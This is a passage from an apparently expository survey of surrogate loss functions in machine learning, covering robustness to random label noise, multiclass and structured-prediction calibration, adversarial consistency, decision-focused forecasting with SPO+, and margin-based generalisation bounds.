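where $\sigma$ sets the width of the step. The loss is close to 1 for badly misclassified points and almost flat there, so distant flipped points have hardly any influence on the gradient. The points that matter are those within a distance of about $\sigma$ from the boundary.

If $\sigma$ is too small, the adversary could have flipped all of the influential points. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when $\sigma$ is at least a certain multiple of opt, the gradient is zero only if the weights are within an angle of order $\sigma$ of the best direction or its exact opposite. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one fresh example for each downhill step, therefore produces at least one good candidate. They run it for different values of $\sigma$ and choose the candidate that makes the fewest errors on new examples. Its error rate is at most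 a constant times opt, plus any chosen $\varepsilon$, and the method needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^4$ examples for $d$ features, up to logarithmic factors.

This guarantee describes how the error scales as opt shrinks. The constants in the proof are so large that it gives no useful bound when opt is 1%. The guarantee also depends on knowing that the features have a well-behaved distribution. For arbitrary features, the hardness results also apply to learners that use nonconvex losses.

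### Losses that are immune to random flips

The sigmoid has another advantage when flips are random. Its values at $m$ and $-m$ always add up to 1. For any loss with $\varphi(m) + \varphi(-m) = K$, where $K$ is a constant, the expected loss after flipping labels with probability $\rho$ is

$$(1-\rho)\,\varphi(m) + \rho\,\varphi(-m) = (1-2\rho)\,\varphi(m) + \rho K.$$

For some losses, the expected loss under random label flips is the clean loss multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The flips therefore leave the minimiser unchanged, whatever the model class. Researchers call such losses symmetric.

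A symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line, because $\varphi(-m) = K - \varphi(m)$ makes any convex $\varphi$ concave as well. The classical surrogates are never negative, which rules out a sloping line, so only a constant would be left.

van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, accepted the straight line. Their "unhinged" loss is $\varphi(m) = 1 - m$, the hinge loss without the hinge. It becomes negative when the margin is above 1 and has no lower bound, so the learner has to limit the length of the weight vector. The unhinged loss is convex and calibrated as long as scores are bounded. It escapes Long and Servedio's theorem because it doesn't approach zero at large margins. The correctly labelled copies of a distant point earn a large negative loss, which compensates for the large positive loss on the flipped copies.

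For a linear predictor, the average unhinged loss is $1 - w\cdot \mathbb E[y\,x]$, so the weights of a given length that minimise it point in the direction of $\mathbb E[y\,x]$, the average of the feature vectors after multiplying each by its label. Flipping labels at random with probability $\rho$ multiplies this average by $1-2\rho$, so its direction stays the same for any flip rate below one half. On the four points with $g = 0.01$, that direction is $(1.03, 0.03)$, which classifies every point correctly.

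Strong regularisation has a similar effect on other convex losses. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that as the penalty on the squared length of the weight vector grows, the direction that minimises any twice-differentiable loss in Long and Servedio's family approaches the unhinged one, because all margins are then close to zero, where the loss is nearly straight. So logistic regression with a strong enough penalty would also classify the four points correctly, without changing the convex loss or the linear model.

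But immunity to flips doesn't guarantee a good classifier, since a loss that is always zero is also immune. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, replied with data on which the unhinged loss performs no better than chance even when all the labels are correct. A quarter of the examples are at $(1, 0)$, a quarter very close to $(0.01, 1)$ and half at $(0.01, -0.02)$, all with the label $+1$. The first feature alone classifies them perfectly. The unhinged loss instead uses their average, about $(0.26, 0.24)$, as the weights. This gives the last group a score of about $-0.002$, so the predictor misclassifies half of the examples. The loss is immune in the sense that random flips don't make this result worse.

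Here the distant points determine the average, as they did in the four-group example of the last section. Long and Servedio note that the unhinged loss rewards a larger margin on a correct example as much as progress on a wrong one. They add that it has been reasonably accurate on natural data, which doesn't surprise them because the method is closely related to a simple and often successful classifier that models each class as a round Gaussian cloud.

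Squared loss has the same strength and weakness. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a proof by Naresh Manwani and P. S. Sastry that squared loss is immune to random label flips when the predictor is linear, because the flips only multiply the best weights by $1-2\rho$. But on Long and Servedio's original four points with $g = 0.01$, minimizing squared loss without any flips gives weights of about $(1.03, 11.0)$, which misclassify both penalizers.

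Nonconvexity doesn't guarantee that a loss tolerates label noise. The Savage loss isn't symmetric, since the sum of its values at $m$ and $-m$ rises from one half at margin zero to almost 1 at large margins. Van Rooyen and colleagues give evidence that some of the nonconvex losses proposed for noisy labels still lose accuracy under random label flips when the predictor is linear.

### Early experiments with nonconvex losses

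Some researchers had given up convexity before these theorems appeared. Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006), in *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, trained support vector machines with the ramp loss, which is a hinge loss clipped at a maximum value:

$$R_s(m) = \min\big(1-s,\ \max(0,\,1-m)\big).$$

When $s = -1$, the loss is symmetric and its maximum is 2. The ramp equals the hinge loss minus a second hinge, $\max(0, s-m)$. Collobert and colleagues replaced the subtracted hinge with a line that touches it at the current solution, solved the resulting convex problem, and repeated with a new line. Each step is therefore as manageable as training an ordinary support vector machine, but the final solution may not be the global minimum.

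*Trading Convexity for Scalability* uses the ramp loss mainly for speed. In a standard support vector machine, every misclassified training example is a support vector, one of the examples that determine the boundary and that the program has to keep. With the ramp loss, badly misclassified examples are no longer support vectors, so large problems are faster to solve. Accuracy on real data improved only modestly, and the paper describes similarly modest gains in earlier work with nonconvex losses.

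Yoav Freund, one of the inventors of AdaBoost, introduced RobustBoost in *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009). Its loss changes shape during training, and in later rounds it gives little weight to examples far on the wrong side of the decision boundary. Freund tested it on the 21-feature problem with 800 examples and 10% of labels flipped. Measured against the clean labels, AdaBoost had an error rate of 24.3%, LogitBoost 22.6% and RobustBoost 5.5%. When RobustBoost's target was a positive margin instead of just a correct label, its error rate fell to 0.9%. The convex methods did badly on the training set, so the problem was underfitting. LogitBoost classified the far points and pullers correctly, but its predictions on the penalizers were almost random.

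Freund also tried a second problem, in which no combination of the simple rules fits the true boundary exactly, and the difference was smaller. With 10% of the labels flipped, AdaBoost was wrong on 11.5% of the clean labels, LogitBoost on 7.1% and RobustBoost on 4.3%.

Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, repeated the 21-feature test with 1,600 examples, several flip rates and two margin widths. They also included BrownBoost, an older nonconvex method by Freund. The table gives average error rates on new data with the true labels.

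| Margin | Labels flipped | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost | RobustBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% | 1% |
| Narrow | 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% | 5% |
| Narrow | 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% | 12% |
| Wide | 10% | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Wide | 20% | 6% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| Wide | 30% | 12% | 11% | 4% | 3% |

The convex methods fail badly only when the margin is narrow. When the margin is wide and 10% of the labels are flipped, LogitBoost does as well as the nonconvex methods, so noisy labels alone don't make a convex loss a poor choice.

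The nonconvex methods also need more careful tuning. BrownBoost and RobustBoost require the user to set a target error rate, roughly the share of examples to give up on. In one test with 10% flips, a target of 8% left both methods with a 40% error rate on the clean training labels, worse than AdaBoost. A target of 12% brought this down to 14% for BrownBoost and to zero for RobustBoost. Someone who doesn't know the flip rate can't choose the target this precisely, so Cheamanunkul and colleagues had their program start the target at zero and raise it whenever training got stuck. The results in the table come from this version.

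### Keeping the loss and changing the model

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) defended the convex loss in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, starting with an apparent paradox. Many convex surrogates, including the logistic loss, come from proper losses, for which the best prediction is the true probability. After the flips, each of Long and Servedio's four examples has the label $+1$ with probability $1-\rho$, so the best prediction is $1-\rho$ everywhere, which classifies all four correctly. Yet minimising the loss leads to a predictor that is wrong on half of them.

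No linear predictor can make that prediction. With 10% flips, all four points would need a score of about 2.2. The far point requires $w_1 = 2.2$. With that value of $w_1$, the penalizers require $w_2 = -217.5$, but the puller requires $w_2 = 43.5$. The minimiser is a compromise between these requirements.

Mansour and colleagues wrote a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of model from the same convex losses. On these data, it fails when it builds a linear predictor, as Long and Servedio proved, but succeeds when it builds a decision tree. The tree reaches the best possible prediction in one step, because a tree that has not yet split the data predicts the overall share of positive labels, $1-\rho$. The algorithm also succeeds with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar examples, and with branching programs, which resemble trees whose branches can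 rejoin.

The four points are a very easy test for a richer model, since a rule that always predicts $+1$ classifies them all correctly. Even a linear predictor could do this if it had a constant term. But adding the mirror image of each point, with the opposite label, makes the constant term useless without changing the rest of the example. A tree would then need only one split, on whether the first feature is positive, so the conclusion holds for this harder version too.

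The argument also applies to data other than these points. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the examples that reach some leaf of a tree have a positive label. After random flips, the fraction is $\rho + (1-2\rho)\,p$, which is on the same side of one half as $p$. Mansour and colleagues conclude that, for losses that treat the two classes alike, the flips don't change any of the tree's decisions. By the same reasoning, van Rooyen and colleagues observe that every calibrated loss is immune to random flips if the learner can choose any function.

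Mansour and colleagues ran experiments in which they varied the flip rate, the loss and $g$, using three standard losses and one they designed to treat the classes differently. With every loss, the linear predictor's accuracy on the clean labels dropped to 50% once $g$ was small enough, while trees and nearest neighbours always reached the best possible prediction. They also proved that Long and Servedio's result still holds for losses that treat the classes differently, and that the linear minimiser can then be wrong on more than half of the examples.

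Long and Servedio themselves pointed to the role of the model in 2010. They wrote that, in their construction, a linear predictor must make either many errors with small losses or a few with large losses, whereas a learner that could use any function would give all errors equally small losses by predicting with equally low confidence everywhere. They also noted that boosting methods that build branching programs can tolerate random label flips. According to Mansour and colleagues, almost all of the papers that cited the theorem omitted these points and reported only that convex boosting fails under noise.

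Mansour, Nock and Williamson write in the abstract of the published version of *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters* (2023) that "Losses or algorithms are neither to blame." Their discussion in the 2022 version is more cautious. There they say that blaming only the model would also go too far, and that someone who needs a linear predictor, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, may have to give up convexity. They also say, much as Langford does, that a loss is properly part of the problem's definition. Minimising the 0-1 loss on Long and Servedio's data would produce no paradox, since the label flips don't change which rule makes the fewest errors.

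### Rich models can memorise the flips

Mansour and colleagues assume that the learner sees the whole distribution, so they don't consider limited samples. A tree that grows until each leaf contains one example reproduces every flipped label. Deep neural networks can do the same, and in well-known experiments they fitted entirely random labels. A richer model fixes the underfitting that Freund observed but can overfit, and then the choice of loss matters again.

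*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) describes how this works with many labels. A loss is symmetric if its values for all the possible labels add up to the same number, whatever scores the network outputs. Minimising such a loss gives the same answer with and without uniform label noise, provided the learner knows the whole distribution. One symmetric loss is the mean absolute error, $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the recorded label. In earlier experiments that the paper reviews, networks trained with cross-entropy eventually fitted the noise severely, while those trained with $1-p$ resisted it much better. When the labels were clean, however, cross-entropy often gave better results.

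The gradient of $1-p$ is small when the network gives the recorded label a very low probability. This limits the influence of wrong labels, but it also slows learning on examples that are correctly labelled but difficult. The unhinged loss instead keeps rewarding larger scores on examples where the network already predicts the recorded label, and those labels are more likely to be correct.

Lemire Paquin and colleagues derive a version of the unhinged loss for many labels by subtracting from cross-entropy its average over all possible labels. The logarithms cancel and leave

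$$-z_y + \frac1C\sum_{k=1}^{C} z_k,$$

where $y$ is the recorded label. They prove that, apart from scaling and added constants, this is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all labels alike and never increases with the score of the recorded label. It is also what cross-entropy looks like, to a first approximation, when all the scores are equal. That resembles what van Rooyen and colleagues found for two labels, where strongly regularised convex losses behave like the unhinged one. The convexity here is in the scores, and it doesn't carry over to the weights of a network with several layers.

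Their two new losses are compromises between the unhinged loss and $1-p$, with a parameter that controls how quickly the gradient fades on badly misclassified examples. They tested these losses on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, after corrupting labels either uniformly or mostly between similar classes. The new losses were competitive with the best earlier losses for noisy labels. So researchers find it worthwhile to change the loss even when the model can represent almost any function.

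### Which of the two to change

Long and Servedio's failure requires a convex loss, a model that can't express the best prediction, and noisy labels, so removing any one of them prevents it. Cheng and Duchi proposed reducing the noise by collecting more labels for each input. In the four-point example with 10% flips, a majority vote over five independent labels would be wrong 0.9% of the time, below the 1.2% at which the logistic loss starts to fail.

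Diakonikolas and colleagues make the strongest case against the convex loss, because they hold the linear model fixed and prove that a nonconvex loss scales better on well-behaved features. Mansour and colleagues show that convexity alone isn't enough to cause the failure, but their proof doesn't account for limited samples, which make rich models risky. Van Rooyen and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a nonconvex loss takes more computation and may leave the learner at a poor local minimum, while a richer model needs more data. There is therefore more reason to change the loss when data is scarce or the rule must be linear, while a learner with plenty of data can usually keep the convex loss and use a richer model.

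## What if the true loss is not a count of errors?

With two labels, a convex loss that slopes downwards at margin zero is calibrated, and the learner needs only one score per input. Neither is always true with three or more labels, and a good convex surrogate is harder to design when some mistakes are worse than others.

### Three classes and no majority

A classifier for several classes usually computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. In 2001 Koby Crammer and Yoram Singer proposed a hinge loss for this setting. If the correct class is $y$ and class $k$ has score $u_k$, the loss is

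$$\max\big(0,\;1 - u_y + \max_{k\ne y} u_k\big),$$

which is zero only when the correct class leads every other class by at least 1. With two classes it is the ordinary hinge loss.

Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at some input, and the first class leads the next one by $g$, where $g$ is between 0 and 1. The loss is $1-g$ if the label is the first class and at least $1+g$ otherwise, so the expected loss is at least

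$$0.4\,(1-g) + 0.6\,(1+g) = 1 + 0.2\,g.$$

A larger lead for the most likely class therefore raises the expected surrogate loss. Giving another class the highest score raises it more, so the minimum is at three equal scores. Equal scores are also best whenever every class has a probability below one half. Inputs with probabilities (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) then get the same scores, so no rule for turning scores into a class can be right about both. If one class has a probability above one half, a lead of 1 for that class is best and the prediction is correct. With two classes, one always has at least half the probability, so the problem doesn't arise.

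Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, extended calibration to any number of classes and proved that, as with two classes, minimising a surrogate leads to the lowest possible error rate if and only if the surrogate is calibrated. They found that many natural generalisations of two-class methods are not calibrated.

*Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) compares several of these generalisations. One applies the ordinary hinge loss to the score of the correct class and requires the scores to sum to zero. If the class probabilities are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the best scores, meaning those that minimise the expected loss, are $(1, 1, -2)$. These identify the least likely class but not the most likely one. A loss by Yoonkyung Lee, Yi Lin and Grace Wahba keeps the constraint but penalises the scores of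 the wrong classes, adding up $\max(0, 1+u_k)$ over every $k \ne y$. Its best scores here are $(2, -1, -1)$, which correctly identify the most likely class. Cross-entropy is also calibrated, because its best scores are the logarithms of the class probabilities plus a constant.

*Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Liu, 2007) proposes two ways to repair the inconsistent versions. One is to bound the scores. The other is to truncate the hinge, as the ramp loss does, which makes the loss nonconvex.

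Ramaswamy and Agarwal (2014) show in *Convex Calibration Dimension for Multiclass Loss Matrices* that, with three classes, the Crammer-Singer loss is calibrated for a different true loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and one half for abstaining. When every class has probability below one half, any guess has an expected loss above one half, so abstaining is best. The classifier can treat a three-way tie in its scores as a decision to abstain.

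The Crammer-Singer loss can also be the better choice when the model is restricted. Suppose three classes lie at $-1$, $0$ and $1$ on a line. The linear scores $-2x$, $1$ and $2x$ classify all of them correctly, and scaling these scores up enough makes the Crammer-Singer loss zero. That loss is at least 1 on every error, so minimising it must give a perfect classifier. Fitting each class separately against the rest has no such guarantee, because no single threshold separates the middle class from the other two.

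### How many scores does a convex surrogate need?

A true loss with finitely many labels and predictions can be written as a matrix whose entries give the loss for each prediction under each label. Ramaswamy and Agarwal define the matrix's convex calibration dimension as the smallest number of scores per input that a convex surrogate needs to be calibrated for the true loss. The definition allows any rule for turning scores into predictions.

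With $n$ labels, the dimension is at most $n-1$, because a learner can estimate the label probabilities by minimising a squared error and then choose the prediction with the lowest expected true loss. The probabilities sum to 1, so estimating them takes only $n-1$ numbers. The dimension can be much smaller if the true loss has a simple structure.

| True loss | Scores needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
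| 0-1 loss, $n$ classes | $n-1$ | 99 for 100 classes |
| Distance on an ordered scale of $n$ grades | 1 | 1 for 100 grades |
| Number of wrong tags among $T$ yes-or-no tags | at most $T$ | at most 20 for 20 tags |
| NDCG, $r$ documents | at most $r$ | at most 100 for 100 documents |
| Pairwise disagreement, $r$ documents | $\frac{r(r-1)}2-2$ to $\frac{r(r-1)}2$ | 4,948 to 4,950 |
| Mean average precision, $r$ documents | $\frac{r(r-1)}2-4$ to $\frac{r(r+1)}2$ | 4,946 to 5,050 |

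The number of scores needed can be as low as one, as with star ratings. If the loss is the distance between the predicted and true ratings, the best prediction is the median rating, and minimising the absolute error of a single score finds it. The 0-1 loss, however, is hardest when all $n$ classes are about equally likely. A small change in any of the $n-1$ free probabilities can then change the best prediction, so the scores have to reflect all of them.

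The last three rows concern search engines, which rank documents for a query. They usually learn one score per document with a convex surrogate and sort by score. This can work for normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. Each document contributes its normalised relevance multiplied by a weight that depends only on its position. The best ranking therefore sorts documents by their expected normalised relevance, which is one number per document.

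Pairwise disagreement counts the pairs of documents that the ranking puts in the wrong order. Its expected value depends on how likely users are to prefer one document to another, and these preferences need not come from a score for each document. If a third of users prefer the order ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

John Duchi and colleagues showed in 2010 that several popular surrogates with one score per document are not calibrated for this loss. Clément Calauzènes and colleagues later proved that no convex surrogate can be calibrated for it if the search engine ranks documents by sorting their scores. They proved the same for mean average precision, a measure that involves products of the relevance of two documents. Ramaswamy and Agarwal's lower bounds are stronger because they hold for any way of turning the scores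 into a ranking. Any convex surrogate calibrated for these losses needs about $r^2/2$ scores.

A learner with enough scores still has to compute the best prediction from them. For pairwise disagreement, finding the order that violates the fewest preferences is NP-hard in general, so the convex surrogate moves the difficulty from training to ranking the documents. The lower bounds are for surrogates that must work for every possible distribution of labels, and fewer scores may be enough if people's preferences are known to follow a simpler pattern.

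### Sequences and other structured outputs

Labelling each word of a sentence as a name or not a name is an example of structured prediction, in which the output has many connected parts. With $T$ words there are $k = 2^T$ possible outputs, more than a million for 20 words. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, construct a convex surrogate for any true loss $L$ and work out how hard it is to minimise.

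Their quadratic surrogate gives every possible output $c$ a score $f_c$, and when the correct output is $y$ the loss is

$$\Phi(f,y) = \frac1{2k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\big(f_c + L(c,y)\big)^2.$$

The mean minimizes expected squared error, so the best score for each output is minus its expected true loss. The output with the highest score therefore has the lowest expected true loss, so the surrogate is calibrated for any $L$.

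The trouble is the factor of $1/k$. Suppose the true loss is 1 unless the whole sequence is right, and only two sequences are possible, with probabilities $(1+\varepsilon)/2$ and $(1-\varepsilon)/2$. Their best scores are $-(1-\varepsilon)/2$ and $-(1+\varepsilon)/2$. Moving both to $-\frac12$ creates a tie, which can lead to the wrong choice and an excess true loss of $\varepsilon$. Each score has moved by only $\varepsilon/2$, so the surrogate loss rises by

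$$\frac1{2k}\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}4+\frac{\varepsilon^2}4\right) = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4k}.$$

To guarantee an excess true loss below 0.1 with 20 words, the learner must bring the surrogate risk within $2.4\times10^{-9}$ of its minimum.

This is easier when the true loss is Hamming loss, the share of tags that are wrong. A sequence with one mistake in 20 tags has a loss of 0.05. An output's expected Hamming loss is an average of one term per tag, and the learner can build its score in the same way from about $T$ numbers instead of $2^T$. Osokin and colleagues show that when scores are restricted to this form, the required accuracy is $\varepsilon^2/(8T)$, about $6\times10^{-5}$ in the example. The restriction is essential, because without it Hamming loss also requires an accuracy between $\varepsilon^2/(4k)$ and $\varepsilon^2/(2k)$.

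The number of steps follows from the usual bound for stochastic gradient descent. After $N$ steps, the expected gap between the surrogate risk and its minimum is at most $2DM/\sqrt N$, where $D$ bounds the size of the best weights and $M$ that of the gradients. If the required accuracy is $H$, it is enough to have

$$N > \frac{4D^2M^2}{H^2}.$$

Each step uses a new example, so $N$ is also the number of examples. For the whole-sequence loss, the bound on $DM$ is proportional to $k$, so the bound on $N$ grows like $k^4/\varepsilon^4$, or $16^T/\varepsilon^4$. For Hamming loss, $DM$ grows at most like $T^3$, and the bound on $N$ grows like $T^8/\varepsilon^4$. Going from 20 words to 21 multiplies the first bound by 16 and the second by about 1.5. These are worst-case guarantees, and training on real data may take far fewer examples, but they are still a reason to prefer a true loss with partial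 credit if both losses would serve the user equally well.

A surrogate that isn't calibrated can be the more practical choice. Osokin and colleagues consider outputs that fall into a few large blocks, where most of the loss comes from choosing the wrong block and a share $\eta$ comes from choosing the wrong output within it. If the learner gives all outputs in a block the same score, the surrogate provides no guarantee for excess losses up to $\eta/2$. Above that level, the required accuracy depends on the number of blocks instead of the number of outputs, so learning can be exponentially faster. Constraining the scores this way can also raise the best achievable loss by as much as $\eta$. When $\eta$ is small, this may still be better than using a calibrated surrogate that needs more data to minimise than anyone has.

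Before this work, the structured support vector machine was one of the most widely used methods for such problems. Its loss is $\max_c\,(f_c + L(c,y)) - f_y$, which becomes the Crammer-Singer loss if $L$ is the 0-1 loss, so it too can be inconsistent when no class has a probability above one half. Structured versions of the ramp loss are consistent, but they aren't convex.

Nowak-Vila, Bach and Rudi (2019), in *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates*, show what many of the calibrated methods have in common. They write the true loss as an inner product plus a constant,

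$$L(z,y) = \langle\psi(z),\varphi(y)\rangle + c,$$

where $z$ is the prediction. The expected loss of $z$ then depends on the label distribution only through the average of $\varphi(y)$. A smooth convex surrogate can estimate this average, and a separate step called decoding finds the $z$ with the lowest estimated loss. For Hamming loss, the average consists of one number per tag. The theory covers the quadratic surrogate as well as conditional random fields, a standard model for sequences that minimises log loss. Hinge losses don't fit, because their minimisers reveal which answer is best but not the average. One can also reuse a trained model for another true loss with the same $\varphi$ by changing only the decoding step.

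### When an adversary can change the input

Changes to an image that are too small for a person to see can make a neural network misclassify it. Researchers measure resistance to such attacks with an adversarial loss, which is 1 if an adversary can cause a wrong prediction by moving the input $x$ at most a distance $\delta$, and 0 otherwise. The corresponding surrogate is the largest value of $\varphi(y f(x'))$ over all inputs $x'$ within distance $\delta$ of $x$.

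No convex loss $\varphi$ is consistent for this problem on every distribution. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, explains why with a condition from earlier work. A continuous loss that never increases with the margin and approaches zero is adversarially consistent for all distributions exactly when some score $a$ satisfies

$$\tfrac12\big(\varphi(a)+\varphi(-a)\big) < \varphi(0).$$

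When the two labels are equally likely, some score has to have a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Convexity makes this impossible, because the average of a convex function at $a$ and $-a$ is never below its value at zero.

Convex losses fail, for example, when both classes are equally common and spread uniformly over the same ball of radius $\delta$. A classifier that always predicts $+1$ is wrong half the time, and the adversary can't make it worse. Now take a predictor with a score of $0.01$ everywhere except at the exact centre, where the score is $-0.01$. The adversary can move any positive example to the centre and any negative example away from it, so the error rate under attack is 100%. But the adversarial hinge loss is only 1.01, compared with a minimum of 1. Moving the scores closer to zero brings the loss as close to the minimum as we like, while the error rate under attack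 stays at 100%.

The $\rho$-margin loss, $\min(1, \max(0, 1-m/\rho))$, avoids this because it isn't convex. With $\rho=1$, it is the ramp loss clipped at 1. The predictor with the odd point at the centre has an adversarial loss of 1, while a constant score of 1 has a loss of one half. The ordinary sigmoid loss fails the condition even though it isn't convex. Its values at $a$ and $-a$ have the same sum for every $a$, which makes it immune to random label flips. But it also means that when both labels are equally likely, no score has a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Shifting the curve so that the loss at margin zero is above one half fixes this.

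Frank proves that for every adversarially consistent loss, the excess adversarial error is at most a constant times the excess adversarial surrogate risk. For convex losses, such bounds must depend on the distribution. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* likewise finds that, without assumptions about the data, convex losses and the unshifted sigmoid allow no useful adversarial bound for most model classes.

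The failure may be rare in practice, and Frank describes the ball example as atypical. When the data have a probability density, a convex calibrated loss is adversarially consistent exactly when the best robust classifier is unique, apart from differences that don't affect its adversarial error. It is unique in this sense if some optimal attack leaves no region of positive probability where both labels are equally likely. The theorem therefore shows only that the success of adversarial training with a convex loss depends on the data.

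### Forecasts that feed a decision

A delivery company forecasts travel times to choose a route. Its true loss is the time it wastes by acting on the forecast, which may depend little on the size of the forecast error. Suppose route A will take 30 minutes and route B will take 40.

| | Route A | Route B | Squared error | Route chosen | Minutes lost | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual time | 30 | 40 | | | | |
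| Forecast 1 | 36 | 35 | 61 | B | 10 | 12 |
| Forecast 2 | 15 | 50 | 325 | A | 0 | 0 |

The first forecast has less than a fifth of the squared error of the second, but it sends the driver along the slower route.

Training a forecaster for the quality of the resulting decisions is called decision-focused learning. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas (2022), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, study decisions $w$ with a linear cost $c\cdot w$, where $c$ is unknown when the decision is made. Let $\hat c$ be the forecast and $w^*(c)$ the cheapest decision when the costs are $c$. The true loss is the regret, $c\cdot w^*(\hat c) - c\cdot w^*(c)$. Like the 0-1 loss, it is flat almost everywhere and jumps when the forecast changes the decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas replace it with a convex upper bound called SPO+:

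$$\max_{w}\,(c-2\hat c)\cdot w \;+\; 2\,\hat c\cdot w^*(c) \;-\; c\cdot w^*(c).$$

With two routes, SPO+ is a hinge loss that accounts for the time lost by choosing the slower one. If A is really faster by $d$ minutes and its predicted lead is $\hat d$, the loss is $\max(0,\,d-2\hat d)$. This is zero once the predicted lead is at least half the real one, so the second forecast isn't penalised for exaggerating the lead. For larger problems, computing a gradient means solving an optimisation problem for each training example, which can make training slow.

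Squared error is sound in principle, because the expected cost of a decision depends only on the average of $c$, which squared error estimates when the learner can choose any function. As with classification, the choice of surrogate matters more when the model is too simple. Suppose that at traffic levels 1, 2 and 3, A's lead over B is $-2$, $-2$ and $26$ minutes, and the forecast must be a straight line. Least squares forecasts leads of about $-6.7$, $7.3$ and $21.3$, so the driver takes the wrong route at level 2. The line with values $-15$, $-1$ and $13$ has a much larger squared error, but its SPO+ loss is zero and it always selects the faster route.

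In Elmachtoub and Grigas's simulations of shortest paths on a grid, SPO+ beat least squares most clearly when travel costs were strongly nonlinear and the forecaster was linear. There is less reason to train on decisions when the model can represent the true relationship. Yichun Hu, Nathan Kallus and Xiaojie Mao (2022) showed in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* that, in that case, ordinary forecasting followed by optimisation can reach low regret with fewer examples than training on decisions directly.

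SPO+ can also choose the wrong route when delays are lopsided, even if the forecaster can predict any number. Suppose A is one minute faster on 80% of days and ten minutes slower on the rest, with nothing to tell the days apart. B is then faster by 1.2 minutes on average. The expected SPO+ loss of a forecast lead $\hat d$ for A is

$$0.8\max(0,\,1-2\hat d) + 0.2\max(0,\,10+2\hat d),$$

which is lowest at $\hat d = 0.5$, so the driver takes A every day. Near zero, the slope of this loss depends on how often each route wins and not on by how much. Elmachtoub and Grigas's consistency proof excludes such cases by assuming, among other conditions, that costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean. Squared error needs no such assumption and would choose B.

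## What does a surrogate offer besides tractability?

With unlimited computation, a learner could minimise the number of training errors directly, but there would still be two reasons to minimise a surrogate. The training examples are only a sample of the cases the predictor will be used on, and how serious each kind of mistake is may change after training.

### Choosing between predictors without errors

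By Cover's formula, halfspaces can label $N$ points in every possible way once there are at least $N-1$ features. A learner can then always reach zero training errors, even on random labels, so doing so is no evidence that it will predict well on new data. The error count also can't be used to choose among error-free halfspaces. Bartlett and colleagues point out that a surrogate can have a regularising effect here. For some model classes that are too rich for any guarantee about the predictor with the fewest training errors, one can still bound the risk of the predictor that minimises the surrogate.

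Evidence from boosting prompted much of this theory. In *Boosting the Margin* (1998), Schapire, Freund and colleagues ran AdaBoost with decision trees on a letter-recognition data set. After five trees, the combined classifier made no training errors and had a test error of 8.4%. After 1,000 trees, with more than two million nodes in total, the test error had fallen to 3.1%. The training error couldn't explain the improvement, because it had been zero since the fifth tree.

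But the margins had changed. When the trees' weights sum to one, an example's margin is the total weight of the trees that vote for the correct label minus the total weight of those that vote for the most popular wrong label. After five trees, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 trees none did.

Schapire and colleagues proved that large margins limit the test error. For two labels, with high probability over the sample of $n$ examples, every weighted vote satisfies

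$$\text{error} \;\le\; \text{share of training margins} \le\theta \;+\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln n\,\ln|H|}{\theta^2 n}}\right),$$

where $|H|$ is the number of possible trees and $\theta$ is any margin we choose. The number of trees in the vote doesn't appear.

The proof approximates the full weighted vote with a smaller one, in which $k$ trees are drawn at random, each with probability equal to its weight, and given equal votes. If an example has a margin above $\theta$ in the full vote, its margin in the small vote falls below $\theta/2$ with probability at most $e^{-k\theta^2/8}$. There are at most $|H|^k$ small votes, few enough that training performance is a reliable guide to all of them at once. A larger margin allows a smaller $k$ and therefore a tighter bound. Schapire and colleagues describe the bounds as too loose for numerical predictions, though the bounds do explain the shape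 of the curves.

For halfspaces, the margin that matters is the distance from the boundary, since multiplying all the weights by ten makes every score ten times larger without changing any prediction. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, settled how much this distance helps, up to constant factors. If all feature vectors have length at most 1 and every training example is at least $\gamma$ from the boundary, the error rate is at most a constant times

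$$\frac{\ln(e\gamma^2 n)}{\gamma^2 n},$$

plus a small allowance for an unlucky sample. With 10,000 examples, doubling $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces this expression from 0.056 to 0.017. The number of features is irrelevant. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025), by the same two researchers, does the same for weighted votes.

This is a good argument for a loss that depends on the margin, but not for a convex one. The bounds depend on the number of training examples with margins below some threshold, which is as nonconvex as the 0-1 loss. A learner with unlimited computing power could minimise that number directly.

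### Which separator gradient descent finds

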